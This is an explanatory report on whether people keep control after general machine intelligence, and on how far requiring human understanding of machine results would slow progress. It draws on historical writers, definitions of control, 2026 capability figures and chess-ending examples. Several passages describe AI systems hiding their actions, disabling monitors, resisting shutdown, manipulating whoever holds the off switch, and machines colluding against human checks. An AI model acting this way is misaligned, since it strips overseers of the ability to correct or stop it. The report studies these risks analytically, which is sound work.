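# Human control after general machine intelligence, and the trade-off between caution and progress

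## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long asked whether people could still direct their own affairs once machines can do most human intellectual work. Two claims shape the debate. The first is that progress slows if machines are allowed to add to knowledge only what people can understand. The second is that once general machine intelligence exists, people are unlikely to keep the ability to bring about the future they choose and avoid the ones they reject.

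Suppose a machine designs a drug that cures a disease in every trial, but no chemist can explain how it works. A country that uses the drug at once has the cure, but depends on a drug whose failures nobody can foresee. If it waits for its chemists to work out the mechanism, it will understand what it is using, but its patients will stay ill in the meantime. Now suppose the same choice arises for thousands of results, each building on the last. A country that never waits will have far better medicine and little idea of how any of it works. A more cautious country will understand all its medicine but have much less of it, and may end up buying medicine it doesn't understand from the first country.

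The two claims create a trade-off. When machines advance beyond what people understand, people control them less well, but making machines wait for people slows progress and lets those who do not wait get ahead. Under such a waiting rule, called a comprehension requirement in this report, nobody relies on a machine's result or builds on it until people understand it.

The claim about progress follows almost directly from the fact that a chain of work moves no faster than its slowest necessary step. If human understanding is a necessary step, and a slow one, it limits how fast the work can go. This doesn't establish how large the loss would be, or whether people could just check that a result is right without understanding why. The claim about control needs more premises, each open to doubt: that machines will become much more capable than people, that understanding matters for control, and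 that no other safeguard could make up for a lack of understanding. For example, people already rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they cannot follow, yet they mostly keep the power to dismiss them.

### General machine intelligence and superintelligence

General machine intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at about human level or above. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best people in almost every intellectual field. An argument that nobody could control a superintelligence has little bearing on a machine that matches a competent office worker, unless the weaker machine soon leads to the stronger one.

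"About human level" is a loose phrase. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay urging governments to stop short of AGI, Aguirre (2025) asks which humans and which tasks the comparison refers to, and how it should treat abilities that are already superhuman. He replaces the single scale with three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A machine counts as AGI only if it matches or exceeds top human capability in all three at once. A chess program is extremely competent but narrow, and a chat assistant that needs someone to check its every step is general but hardly autonomous. In Aguirre's view, the combination of all three makes people so effective, and it would let a machine replace a person outright instead of helping one. He describes superintelligence as a rival to whole companies and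 nations, since it could run hundreds of times faster than a person, work with far more information at once and form groups that work better than human organisations do.

His definition requires more than the plain one given above, and the difference explains much of the disagreement over whether the systems of 2026 qualify. A model might answer hard questions in every academic subject but lose its way in a month-long project. Someone who looks for breadth and high test scores will call it AGI, while someone who wants a machine that can hold down a professional's job unsupervised will not, even if they agree on all the facts. Uneven ability makes classification harder still, because a system can be far better than any human at one task and worse than a beginner at the next, and there is no agreed rule for averaging the two.

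The definition also affects how much progress caution would sacrifice. Aguirre argues that people can get the benefits they want from what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that may be very powerful but do not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. If he is right, the trade-off between caution and progress is much milder than the two claims suggest. He is writing as an advocate, though, and how far such tools could advance science is an empirical question. He is blunter about control, asking how anyone could control something that people can neither understand nor predict, as if the answer were obvious. It isn't quite, since people do control some things they understand poorly, but his question does show how much of the argument that people would lose control rests on a lack of understanding.

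### How the claims took shape

The fear that machines will come to rule people is older than the computer. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country whose people had destroyed their machines to prevent this. They took the most cautious course open to them, which also meant giving up the progress that the machines made possible.

Eighty years later, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, turned the satire into a forecast. He disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. He described a machine that would start simple and learn from experience, trained by a teacher with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He also wanted it to have a random element, so that its training would not completely determine its behaviour. If such machines were possible, he argued, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers",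 because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, and cited Butler.

Turing's premises concern the machines' ability, lifespan and communication, but the conclusion he introduces with "therefore" concerns who rules, and he did not explain how one leads to the other. He did touch on the problem of understanding when he remarked in passing that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do in trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard set by the machines.

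Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered one way to bridge the gap. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people can lose control of a machine because they understand it too slowly. He rejected the idea that people can always step in and correct a machine because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had written it. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine's behaviour. But this might take years or generations, and criticism cannot prevent harm if it arrives after the machine has finished its task. Similarly, a driver may react only when the car has already hit the wall. To ward off disaster, he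 concluded, understanding must develop as fast as the machine's performance.

This can happen without a hostile machine. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. The factory does exactly that, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should.

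People can satisfy Wiener's condition by learning to understand faster or by slowing the machines down. He proposed no rule, but he ended by warning scientists against the naive assumption that the faster they rush to employ new powers, the better. His evidence was thin, since he reasoned by analogy from checkers, a game with fixed rules and nothing at stake, to war and business. He also didn't think machines were about to overtake people in every respect. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time at least, though that level would keep rising.

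Wiener also observed that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Five years later Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published an argument that depends on having both.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was "docile enough"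 to tell them how to control it.

This step in the argument links AGI to superintelligence, and it is less certain than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that can improve its own design might make only small improvements, or take a long time to find each one. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the machine's intelligence may grow slowly rather than explosively.

Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who repeat the passage usually drop the proviso. They usually also drop the paper's opening line, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. With both restored, the argument looks more like a gamble. People need the machine soon because they can't solve their own problems, and they will have to learn from the machine itself how to control it. That advice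 would be the sort of result that people might be unable to check. Good did not expect people to understand the machines for long. He thought a theory of the brain would partly explain the first machine's behaviour, but machines would design the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at. Requiring people to understand each new machine would delay the intelligence explosion at every generation. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant of thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the explosion.

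Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added competition to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines or machine-assisted people to exceed human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered two ways of making a superhuman machine safe to use. The first was to lock it up, which he thought hopeless because it would think far faster than the people confining it. The second was to build rules into it, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. He also thought outright bans would fail, because the advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first.

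This adds a rival to Wiener's choice. Deciding to go slower is no longer enough, because the rival may decide otherwise. Vinge offered the point about rules as his opinion and gave no example of a rule and its drawbacks. Aguirre takes the opposite view of bans and points to technologies on which he thinks humanity has already set limits, including nuclear weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

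Vinge also gives an early form of the claim about progress, in a passage on what would happen if machine intelligence turned out to be impossible. He supposed that computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world might look back on a golden age, but progress would have ended. Human minds limit progress in this scenario. As a remedy, he suggested the other way of meeting Wiener's condition, which is to raise people's abilities by joining them more closely to computers, for instance by letting teams of humans and machines enter chess tournaments.

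Wiener and Vinge disagreed about whether people could eventually understand any machine. Wiener allowed that they might. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at one human insight. If machines are only faster than people, requiring people to understand their results slows progress to the speed of human study. If machines differ from people as people differ from dogs, people will never understand some results, however long they study them, and for those results the requirement amounts to a ban. Nobody in 1993 had evidence for either view, and the dog is only an analogy.

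### What systems can do in late 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR) listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot give reliable readings beyond 16 hours. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that humans solve completely, have risen even faster. The best model scored about half of one per cent in March 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on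 ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation) gave Astra 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models and does not claim that Astra is AGI. That month the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived" over an article in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that Astra qualifies. Autonomy is the weak point on Aguirre's definition. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

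## What it means to control a machine and to control events

People control a machine when they step in to rescue an agent's task, as they often had to with OpenAI's agent. The claim that people will lose control after AGI is about their control over events, which is broader. People can have either kind of control without the other, but writers on the subject often treat losing one as the same as losing the other.

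In a hypothetical country, machines run the power grid, hospitals and food deliveries, and the government has a switch that turns them all off. The switch works, and no machine would resist it. But the engineers who once ran the grid have retired, and thousands of people would die in the first week without power. The government has complete control of its machines, but that control is of little use because it can't accept the consequences of pressing the switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a milder version, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

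The blog post *What Success Might Look Like* opens with a story that is close to the opposite case. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence, SuperMind, works at a level she cannot comprehend. A copy of it called Bob looks after her and carries out her plans. Suppose SuperMind is loyal but Alice cannot correct it. She then gets what she wants more reliably than any chief executive does today. But if SuperMind began to pursue other goals, she would probably not notice, and could do nothing about it if she did. For now, she controls events through a machine she does not control, though whether this counts as control depends on the definition.

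### Definitions that start from the machine

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the AI control problem and related terms. Some require only that the machine behave well, for example that it "won't want to do bad things". Others require that it stay strictly under human control however intelligent it becomes. Alice's situation meets the first kind of definition but not the second. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how humanity can remain "safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

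Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives to the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy says that in this last case the AI is in control. He also discusses a hybrid, in which human and machine merge into one entity, but he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out of the joint decisions.

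The passenger with explicit control has the most control of the car but may die on the highway, an outcome he presumably did not want. The aligned car leaves more to the machine's judgement and serves him better. So a person can gain control over events by giving up some control of the machine, provided it judges well. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. He argues that keeping people in charge is unsafe because they can give contradictory or malicious orders, and that putting the machine in charge takes control away from people. He concludes that neither option provides both control and safety.

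His scale measures how much the machine decides, but not whether the passenger can reverse the decision. If a car heads for the gym, the passenger has far more control when it turns round on request than when it locks its doors. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is its executive director, makes this ability central to his definition of meaningful human control. In *Control Inversion*, he says that people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not have this level of control over a superintelligence.

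Aguirre separates control from alignment, a looser term that usually means a machine has the goals people want it to have. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, illustrates the difference with parents and children. Parents who force a drug-addicted child into rehabilitation and monitor the child constantly have control without alignment. They have alignment without control if the child turns out as they hoped but tries to live independently. The post suggests that people may have to accept superintelligent machines that are aligned but not controlled. The comparison makes such machines look safer than it should, because parents have known their child for years and a superintelligent machine would be far more able than a child to take over the world.

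Comprehensibility is the property in Aguirre's list that matters most for the trade-off between caution and progress. If control includes understanding by definition, then people cannot control a machine they cannot understand, and no evidence is needed to show it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines comprehension and control separately. Comprehension is the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do, and instruction is the ability to convey what the system should do. Control is the ability to "retain or regain control of a situation", especially when people cannot comprehend or instruct the system in the normal way. Pulling the plug is the clearest case, because it overrides every other instruction. This definition of control is circular, but it leaves open whether people who lose understanding also lose control, which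 is the question that needs answering in the debate.

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting constraints it could overcome. People would have all the powers on Aguirre's list, but only for as long as the machine let them. Human precedents include the Roman dictator, who took emergency powers on the understanding that he would give them up, and similar powers in modern constitutions. Even in the successful cases, such authority tended to expand and become normal whenever one of the conditions that kept it stable weakened. A dictator's advantage over the people around him was also limited, so they could resist him if he overstayed, whereas a superintelligence might be beyond anyone's power to resist.

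A machine might also avoid shutdown by manipulating the person who controls the off switch, without tampering with the switch itself. If a chatbot can shape a conversation so that its user never wants to turn it off, a working off button is weak evidence that the user is in charge. Shutdown protects people only if the machine obeys the instruction and does not improperly influence whether they give it.

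### A definition that starts from people's goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and "reliably achieve those ...", which they shorten to the ability to set and get goals. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states.

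Under these qualifications, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen whatever anyone did. A person who wins the lottery honestly does not control the result either, because nobody can reliably win that way. Chin and colleagues call the person or group that sets the goal the "entity". The entity uses a system to achieve the goal, and that system may include other people, institutions or the entity itself.

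An office thermostat illustrates four proposed requirements for control. The people in the building must be able to choose a temperature and change their minds later. The heating system must repeatedly sense the temperature, decide what to do and act. It must also be powerful enough to cope with the weather, a condition the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the different parts must fit together, so that the heating on one floor does not work against the cooling on the next.

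Defined this way, control does not require power over any particular machine, and people can lose control without a machine gaining any. If courts receive too much AI-generated forged evidence, judges can no longer reliably reach just verdicts, even though no machine is deciding cases. Control also comes in levels and belongs to particular people or organizations. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its driver controls the truck. If the company starts choosing the route, the driver loses some control to the company.

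Alice seems to pass this test, since she sets goals and SuperMind achieves them. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as reliable. If SuperMind will stay loyal only until next spring, their definition gives no firm answer about whether Alice is in control this winter. To say that she has already lost something, we have to add Aguirre's point about what she could do if SuperMind changed.

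Another difficulty is that people can adjust their wishes to what they are likely to get. Someone who learns to want only what a machine provides will achieve all their goals. Chin and colleagues partly allow for this by counting damage to goal-setting as a loss of control. Their example is recommendation systems that radicalise social media users. But it is hard to tell whether a machine has corrupted a person's goals or merely changed their mind.

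### Active and passive loss

Over a hundred experts, including nominees from more than thirty countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report starts with control of the machine, defining loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers a country that could switch off its AI system but couldn't bear the consequences.

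In a footnote, they distinguish active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do, disabling the people or programs that monitor them, or resisting shutdown. This requires machines that are able to undermine control, tend to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity, such as with access to a power grid or permission to move money. In a passive loss, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they gradually lose control. The country with the switch suffered a passive loss as its engineers retired, but the loss would have been active if its machines had cut the wire to the switch.

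People can also give up control on purpose, rather than losing it because a machine escapes or the public gradually stops paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which act on their own in pursuit of goals. Safeguards that catch scheming machines would do little to stop someone from releasing a system deliberately.

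Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think such catastrophes implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. They say that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain but the consequences could be extreme. They judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025 and relied partly on agents failing at long tasks. METR has since measured agents completing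 much longer tasks, which weakens that part of it.

This dispute is only about active loss, because Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss mostly to a separate discussion of human autonomy. An expert's confidence that monitoring will catch a misbehaving machine is no reason to dismiss passive loss, which may involve no misbehaviour. The evidence on passive loss is also different, and comes from early studies of individuals. These suggest that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but they don't show whether a whole society could take back work it had handed over.

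### An autopilot, a minister and an owner

An airline autopilot meets all of Aguirre's conditions fairly well. The crew know roughly what it is doing, and they can give it a new course, limit it, overrule it and switch it off. The passengers can do none of this, but they chose where to go and will very probably get there, so by Chin and colleagues' definition they have some control over their journey. The autopilot is an easy case because its crew can fly without it. If pilots forgot how to fly by hand, they would still have the off switch and their other formal powers, but switching the autopilot off would risk a crash.

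A government minister can overrule her civil servants, but they know far more about her department than she does, and they write the papers she reads and choose the options she sees. Ministers still change policy, sometimes against the wishes of their officials, so control does not require understanding every decision. They can do this partly because they have other sources of information, such as journalists, opposition politicians, outside experts and officials who disagree with each other. None of these is vastly cleverer than the others, and the minister can replace most of her staff. The same safeguards might work with machines if people could set several independent ones to check each other. They would not work if the machines shared the same flaws or colluded, or if every outside expert relied on the same machine for advice.

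Finally, suppose a business owner has always signed whatever his manager proposes, though he has the legal power to refuse. He is in control if he reads each proposal, judges it well and finds every time that the manager is right, but not if he understands none of them and signs because he has no idea what else to do. The signed papers look the same in both cases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a better test of control than the file. People who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit what is happening. One could test the owner by slipping a bad proposal into the pile. To pass, he must spot it in time and be able to run the business if the manager resigns over his refusal. He doesn't need to approve every stationery purchase. Limits on the manager's spending, automatic warnings and a rehearsed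 plan for replacing him could keep the owner in control with much less reading.

Passive loss of control is hard to see. If people approve everything their machines propose, they may be getting excellent advice, or they may have lost the ability to refuse it. Counting how often people overrule the machines cannot distinguish these cases, because the number would be low in both. Someone would have to find out what happens when the advice is bad, and whether people could manage for a while without it.

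### Whether humanity controls events now

Anyone who says that people will lose control over events assumes that they have it now. Some writers argue that humanity has never had this control and so can't lose it.

There is a reasonable case that people have little control over large social changes. Nobody decided how big cities should get, or how many hours a day people should spend looking at their phones. Both resulted from billions of separate decisions by people responding to prices, rivals and neighbours. Competition can even produce results that nearly everyone dislikes. A firm that gives up a profitable but harmful practice loses customers to one that keeps it, and a state that disarms alone makes itself vulnerable to its neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson also points to cultural drift, in which people's values change over time without anyone choosing the direction. He argues that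 too little now weeds out the harmful changes. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. People can hardly choose among a technology's effects if they can't foresee them.

Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who compare political systems to turbulent ecologies and argue that an outsider can disturb a social system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy and recommend observing how the system works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, since governments and managers commonly steer through constraints and incentives. On this view, control of a society is imperfect but real. For example, the United States set out to put a man on the moon and did so, with as many as 400,000 people working on the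 programme at its height.

That example shows that a government can control a project, but not that humanity controlled the rivalry between two superpowers that made the project attractive. Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires setting goals, and it isn't clear that humanity does so. They say, however, that one can infer a group's goals from its behaviour. Mathematicians collectively pursue mathematical truth, for instance, though nobody officially gave their field that aim. Applying this method to humanity makes control too easy to find. If whatever people end up doing counts as their goal, then warming the climate was one of their goals. A fairer test would be whether people achieve aims they declared in advance, and the record on that is mixed. Countries set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded, but their promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions have so far fallen well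 short of what they said was necessary.

A better reply to the sceptics is that almost nothing large can happen today without people's cooperation, whether or not anyone is directing events. Armies need soldiers who will fire, companies need workers and customers, and governments need officials and taxpayers. One person's refusal seldom matters much, because somebody else will usually take their place, but nobody can replace all the people who refuse together in something like a general strike. Even without a strike, rulers who live off their people's work have some reason to keep them healthy and educated.

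Being needed protects people only up to a point. Slave owners needed their slaves but still treated them brutally. But where people can organise and withdraw their work, the need for them limits how far markets, rivalry and drifting values can move a society against people's interests.

The claim that people will lose control needs restating, because they have only partial control now, much of it as a veto. The question is how much of this control would survive AGI. AGI could take over most intellectual work and, with capable robots, much of the physical work as well. Employers and rulers would then need far less human cooperation, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs has little force. So even if nobody steers the economy now, AGI could still reduce human control by weakening the veto. And if people steer badly while almost everything depends on them, it is hard to see why they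 would steer better once it no longer does.

Holding machines back until humanity understands them would require the sort of collective control that sceptics say humanity now lacks. If competition already determines how fast technology moves, the world may be unable to adopt such a comprehension requirement even if nearly everyone wants one.

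## Why limiting knowledge to what people understand would slow progress

Even if governments could agree to limit knowledge to what people understand, they would still have to decide what counts as understanding, and how much the rule would slow progress depends largely on that definition.

People understand a result when they grasp why it holds well enough to explain it, predict from it and see where it fails. A chemist who understands a new drug can say what it does in the body, guess which patients it might harm and predict the effect of a slightly different molecule. She can learn this by studying the drug, even if a machine picked it from millions of molecules by a method nobody can follow. Understanding the result is harder to separate from understanding the method when a machine decides which patient should receive a kidney, because people then have to understand how it decides.

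The rule must also specify who has to understand. If every user had to, hardly anyone could take an aspirin or board an aeroplane. A more sensible version would require a few specialists who can explain the result and answer questions about it. Even this would slow machines down if the specialists couldn't keep up.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed a milder rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. It would forbid a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, unless its user can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that describes the proposal, predicts that black boxes would rarely if ever pass this test. Unlike a comprehension requirement, Rudin's rule allows a black box that is much more accurate than any readable model, so it can never reduce accuracy by much.

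### The argument

The case that a comprehension requirement slows progress needs five premises:

1. Machines can find useful results faster than people can come to understand them.
2. Some useful results may never fit in a human mind, however long people study them.
3. Under the requirement, nobody uses a result or builds on it before people understand it.
4. No other necessary step, such as testing, takes so long that the wait for understanding makes no difference.
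5. The understanding that people gain by waiting does not speed up later work enough to make up for the wait.

The requirement therefore delays the results that people can eventually understand and forbids the rest. Short versions of the argument tend to omit the last two premises, but it fails without them. For example, if a drug trial takes six years and chemists need only two to work out the mechanism, requiring them to understand it need not delay the drug.

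The delay matters most when results build on one another. If each discovery depends on the one before it, the machine must stop after each one until people understand it. If the discoveries were unrelated, people could study them in any order and use each one as soon as they understood it.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, thought that people should insist on machine knowledge they can follow. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) based much of their case on a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories showed at a 1977 conference in Toronto. The program played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

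Nobody had a complete set of rules for this ending, so Thompson had a computer work out the best move in each of about four million possible positions and store the answers in a table. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts Thompson's explanation of the method. The computer starts from the end of the game and marks every position in which one side is already checkmated. It then marks the positions from which a player can give mate in one move, then those in which every move by the other player allows such a mate, and keeps working backwards. Friedel dates the table to the early 1980s and counts 1.9 million positions, but he and Michie describe the same method and effect on chess players.

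In the chess ending of queen against rook, the side with the queen nearly always wins with best play, and masters thought they knew how. Thompson's program played the rook's side and chose the move that delayed defeat longest. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times to beat it and failed, although every position they faced was a winning one for them. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection, but the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know why, but the program gave no reasons and Thompson could say only that the move was in the table.

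Michie and Johnston concluded that a program can be opaque because it gives too little information or too much. A table gives an answer with no reasons. A program that searches ahead through possible moves can print out all its reasoning, but this may run to millions of positions, too many for anyone to digest. They called the narrow band between these extremes the "human window", where a program stores and calculates about as much as a person can. They estimated that people take in about 30 bits of information a second and can hold seven items in short-term memory. Someone who read one entry of Thompson's table every second, without sleeping, would need 46 days to finish it, and would probably not understand the chess ending any better.

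They accepted that a program inside the window would perform less well, and thought this was acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper relative to people. A faster computer can make up for lost speed, but it doesn't help if the best solution lies outside the window, because no program inside the window will find it.

Their proposal was narrower than requiring people to understand every program, because they had no objection to opaque programs for simple tasks. If a program schedules jobs better than a manager does, the manager has little reason to look inside it. They wanted transparency where people's lives or the economy were at stake, as in air traffic control, nuclear power and missile warning. They also hoped to avoid the delay of deciphering programs afterwards by having engineers design them to use human concepts from the start.

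### Whether some results are beyond people

*Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes ID3, a program by the Sydney computer scientist Ross Quinlan that derives decision rules from examples. Quinlan used it on another chess ending, king and rook against king and knight, to determine whether the side with the rook could force the capture of the knight, or checkmate, by its second move. He chose 49 features for describing a position and gave the program 715 examples. In 34 seconds it produced a procedure made up of 84 tests. The procedure was as accurate as Quinlan's best hand-written program, which had taken him months, and ran five times faster, but a chess master who looked at it could not understand it at all.

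Michie acknowledged that the 34 seconds don't include the work people did to choose the 49 features. Even so, this is a clear example of a useful result that arrived before anyone could understand it. It also shows that size isn't the only obstacle to understanding. The 84 tests would fit on a few sheets of paper, and a patient reader could carry out every one, but they didn't match the ideas that chess players use.

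Neither chess example shows that a result can be permanently beyond human understanding. Friedel once asked a fourteen-year-old guest, Peter Leko, to win with the queen against the computer. Leko was sure he could, but he failed. The next morning at breakfast he said he had found the strategy while lying in bed in the dark, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. Walter Browne, a six-time US champion, had failed to win the same ending, as had Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov in a hurried attempt between rounds at a tournament. Leko could not have memorised the table, but he understood the ending well enough to win it.

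Sometimes people can read and understand what the machine has found, so requiring them to understand it would hardly slow progress. Michie also described Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist in Illinois whose rules for diagnosing soybean diseases were right in 83 per cent of 376 new cases. A program that had learned from 307 earlier cases produced rules that were right in more than 99 per cent of the same 376 cases. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the machine's for his own reference.

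Chess databases have since grown to five hundred trillion positions, covering endings with up to seven pieces, and Friedel calls their play completely incomprehensible. Nobody has proved that it must stay incomprehensible, and a short explanation might exist that nobody has found, as it did for Leko. The second premise is therefore a reasonable guess, supported by the limits of human memory and by Vinge's comparison with dogs. But the argument also holds if understanding is only delayed. If people would need two hundred years to understand a cure, a rule that makes them wait is as bad as a ban for everyone now alive.

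### Christiano's particle accelerator

Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or turn it down because they don't understand it. If they turn it down, Christiano says, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

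He doesn't say how large the space is, and nobody knows. The loss also depends on what people would build instead. Suppose the AI's inscrutable design reaches a certain energy for a billion dollars, and the best design physicists can understand does it for 1.1 billion. Refusing the AI's design costs an extra hundred million dollars, which may be a fair price for knowing what one is building. If no design that people can understand would work at all, they lose every discovery the accelerator would have made possible.

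Approving a design and watching what happens is reasonable when failure does little harm and is easy to see. A chess player who wrongly trusts Thompson's table loses a game, but a government that trusts the accelerator design may spend years building it before anyone discovers a fault. With some machines, the first failure might be impossible to repair. Some results therefore need more than a trial, though people may be able to check a design thoroughly without fully understanding it.

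In the same interview, Christiano gave a reason to expect machines to outpace people in science. Chess once seemed to require a person's whole intelligence, but a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it better than any human. He said science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He thought it conceivable that a machine no smarter than a crow could far outperform people at science if it were designed for the purpose, though he offered no evidence that this would happen.

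### How much one slow step matters

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that machines accelerate, and *s* is how many times faster they make it. The rest of the job, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

Suppose a research project used to take 100 weeks, and people spent ten of those weeks understanding the results. Machines now do the other 90 weeks of work a hundred times faster, in 0.9 weeks. If people still need their ten weeks, the project takes 10.9 weeks and is about nine times faster than before. If engineers then make the machines another ten times faster, the project still takes just over ten weeks. The table shows how the overall speedup changes with the share of time that people need.

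| Share of original time spent on understanding | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast machines | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster if nobody waits to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 10% | about 9 | 10 | about 111 |
| 1% | about 50 | 100 | about 101 |

Understanding becomes a bottleneck even if it used to be a small part of the work. If a research project takes 100 weeks and people spend one of them on understanding, nobody would notice the delay. But once machines cut the other 99 weeks to about one, understanding takes up about half the project, and requiring it roughly halves the speed of research.

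These shares are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also assumes that people need as long to understand a machine's result as they needed for their own. They may well need longer, because researchers who make a discovery themselves come to understand much of it along the way, while those who receive it from a machine have to start from nothing. If the ten weeks become twenty, the project is less than five times faster than before. But the machine might explain its results well and cut the ten weeks to two.

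More specialists would reduce some of the delay, because ten teams could study ten unrelated results at once. But more teams would help little when each result depends on the last, because the next result does not exist until someone has understood the previous one.

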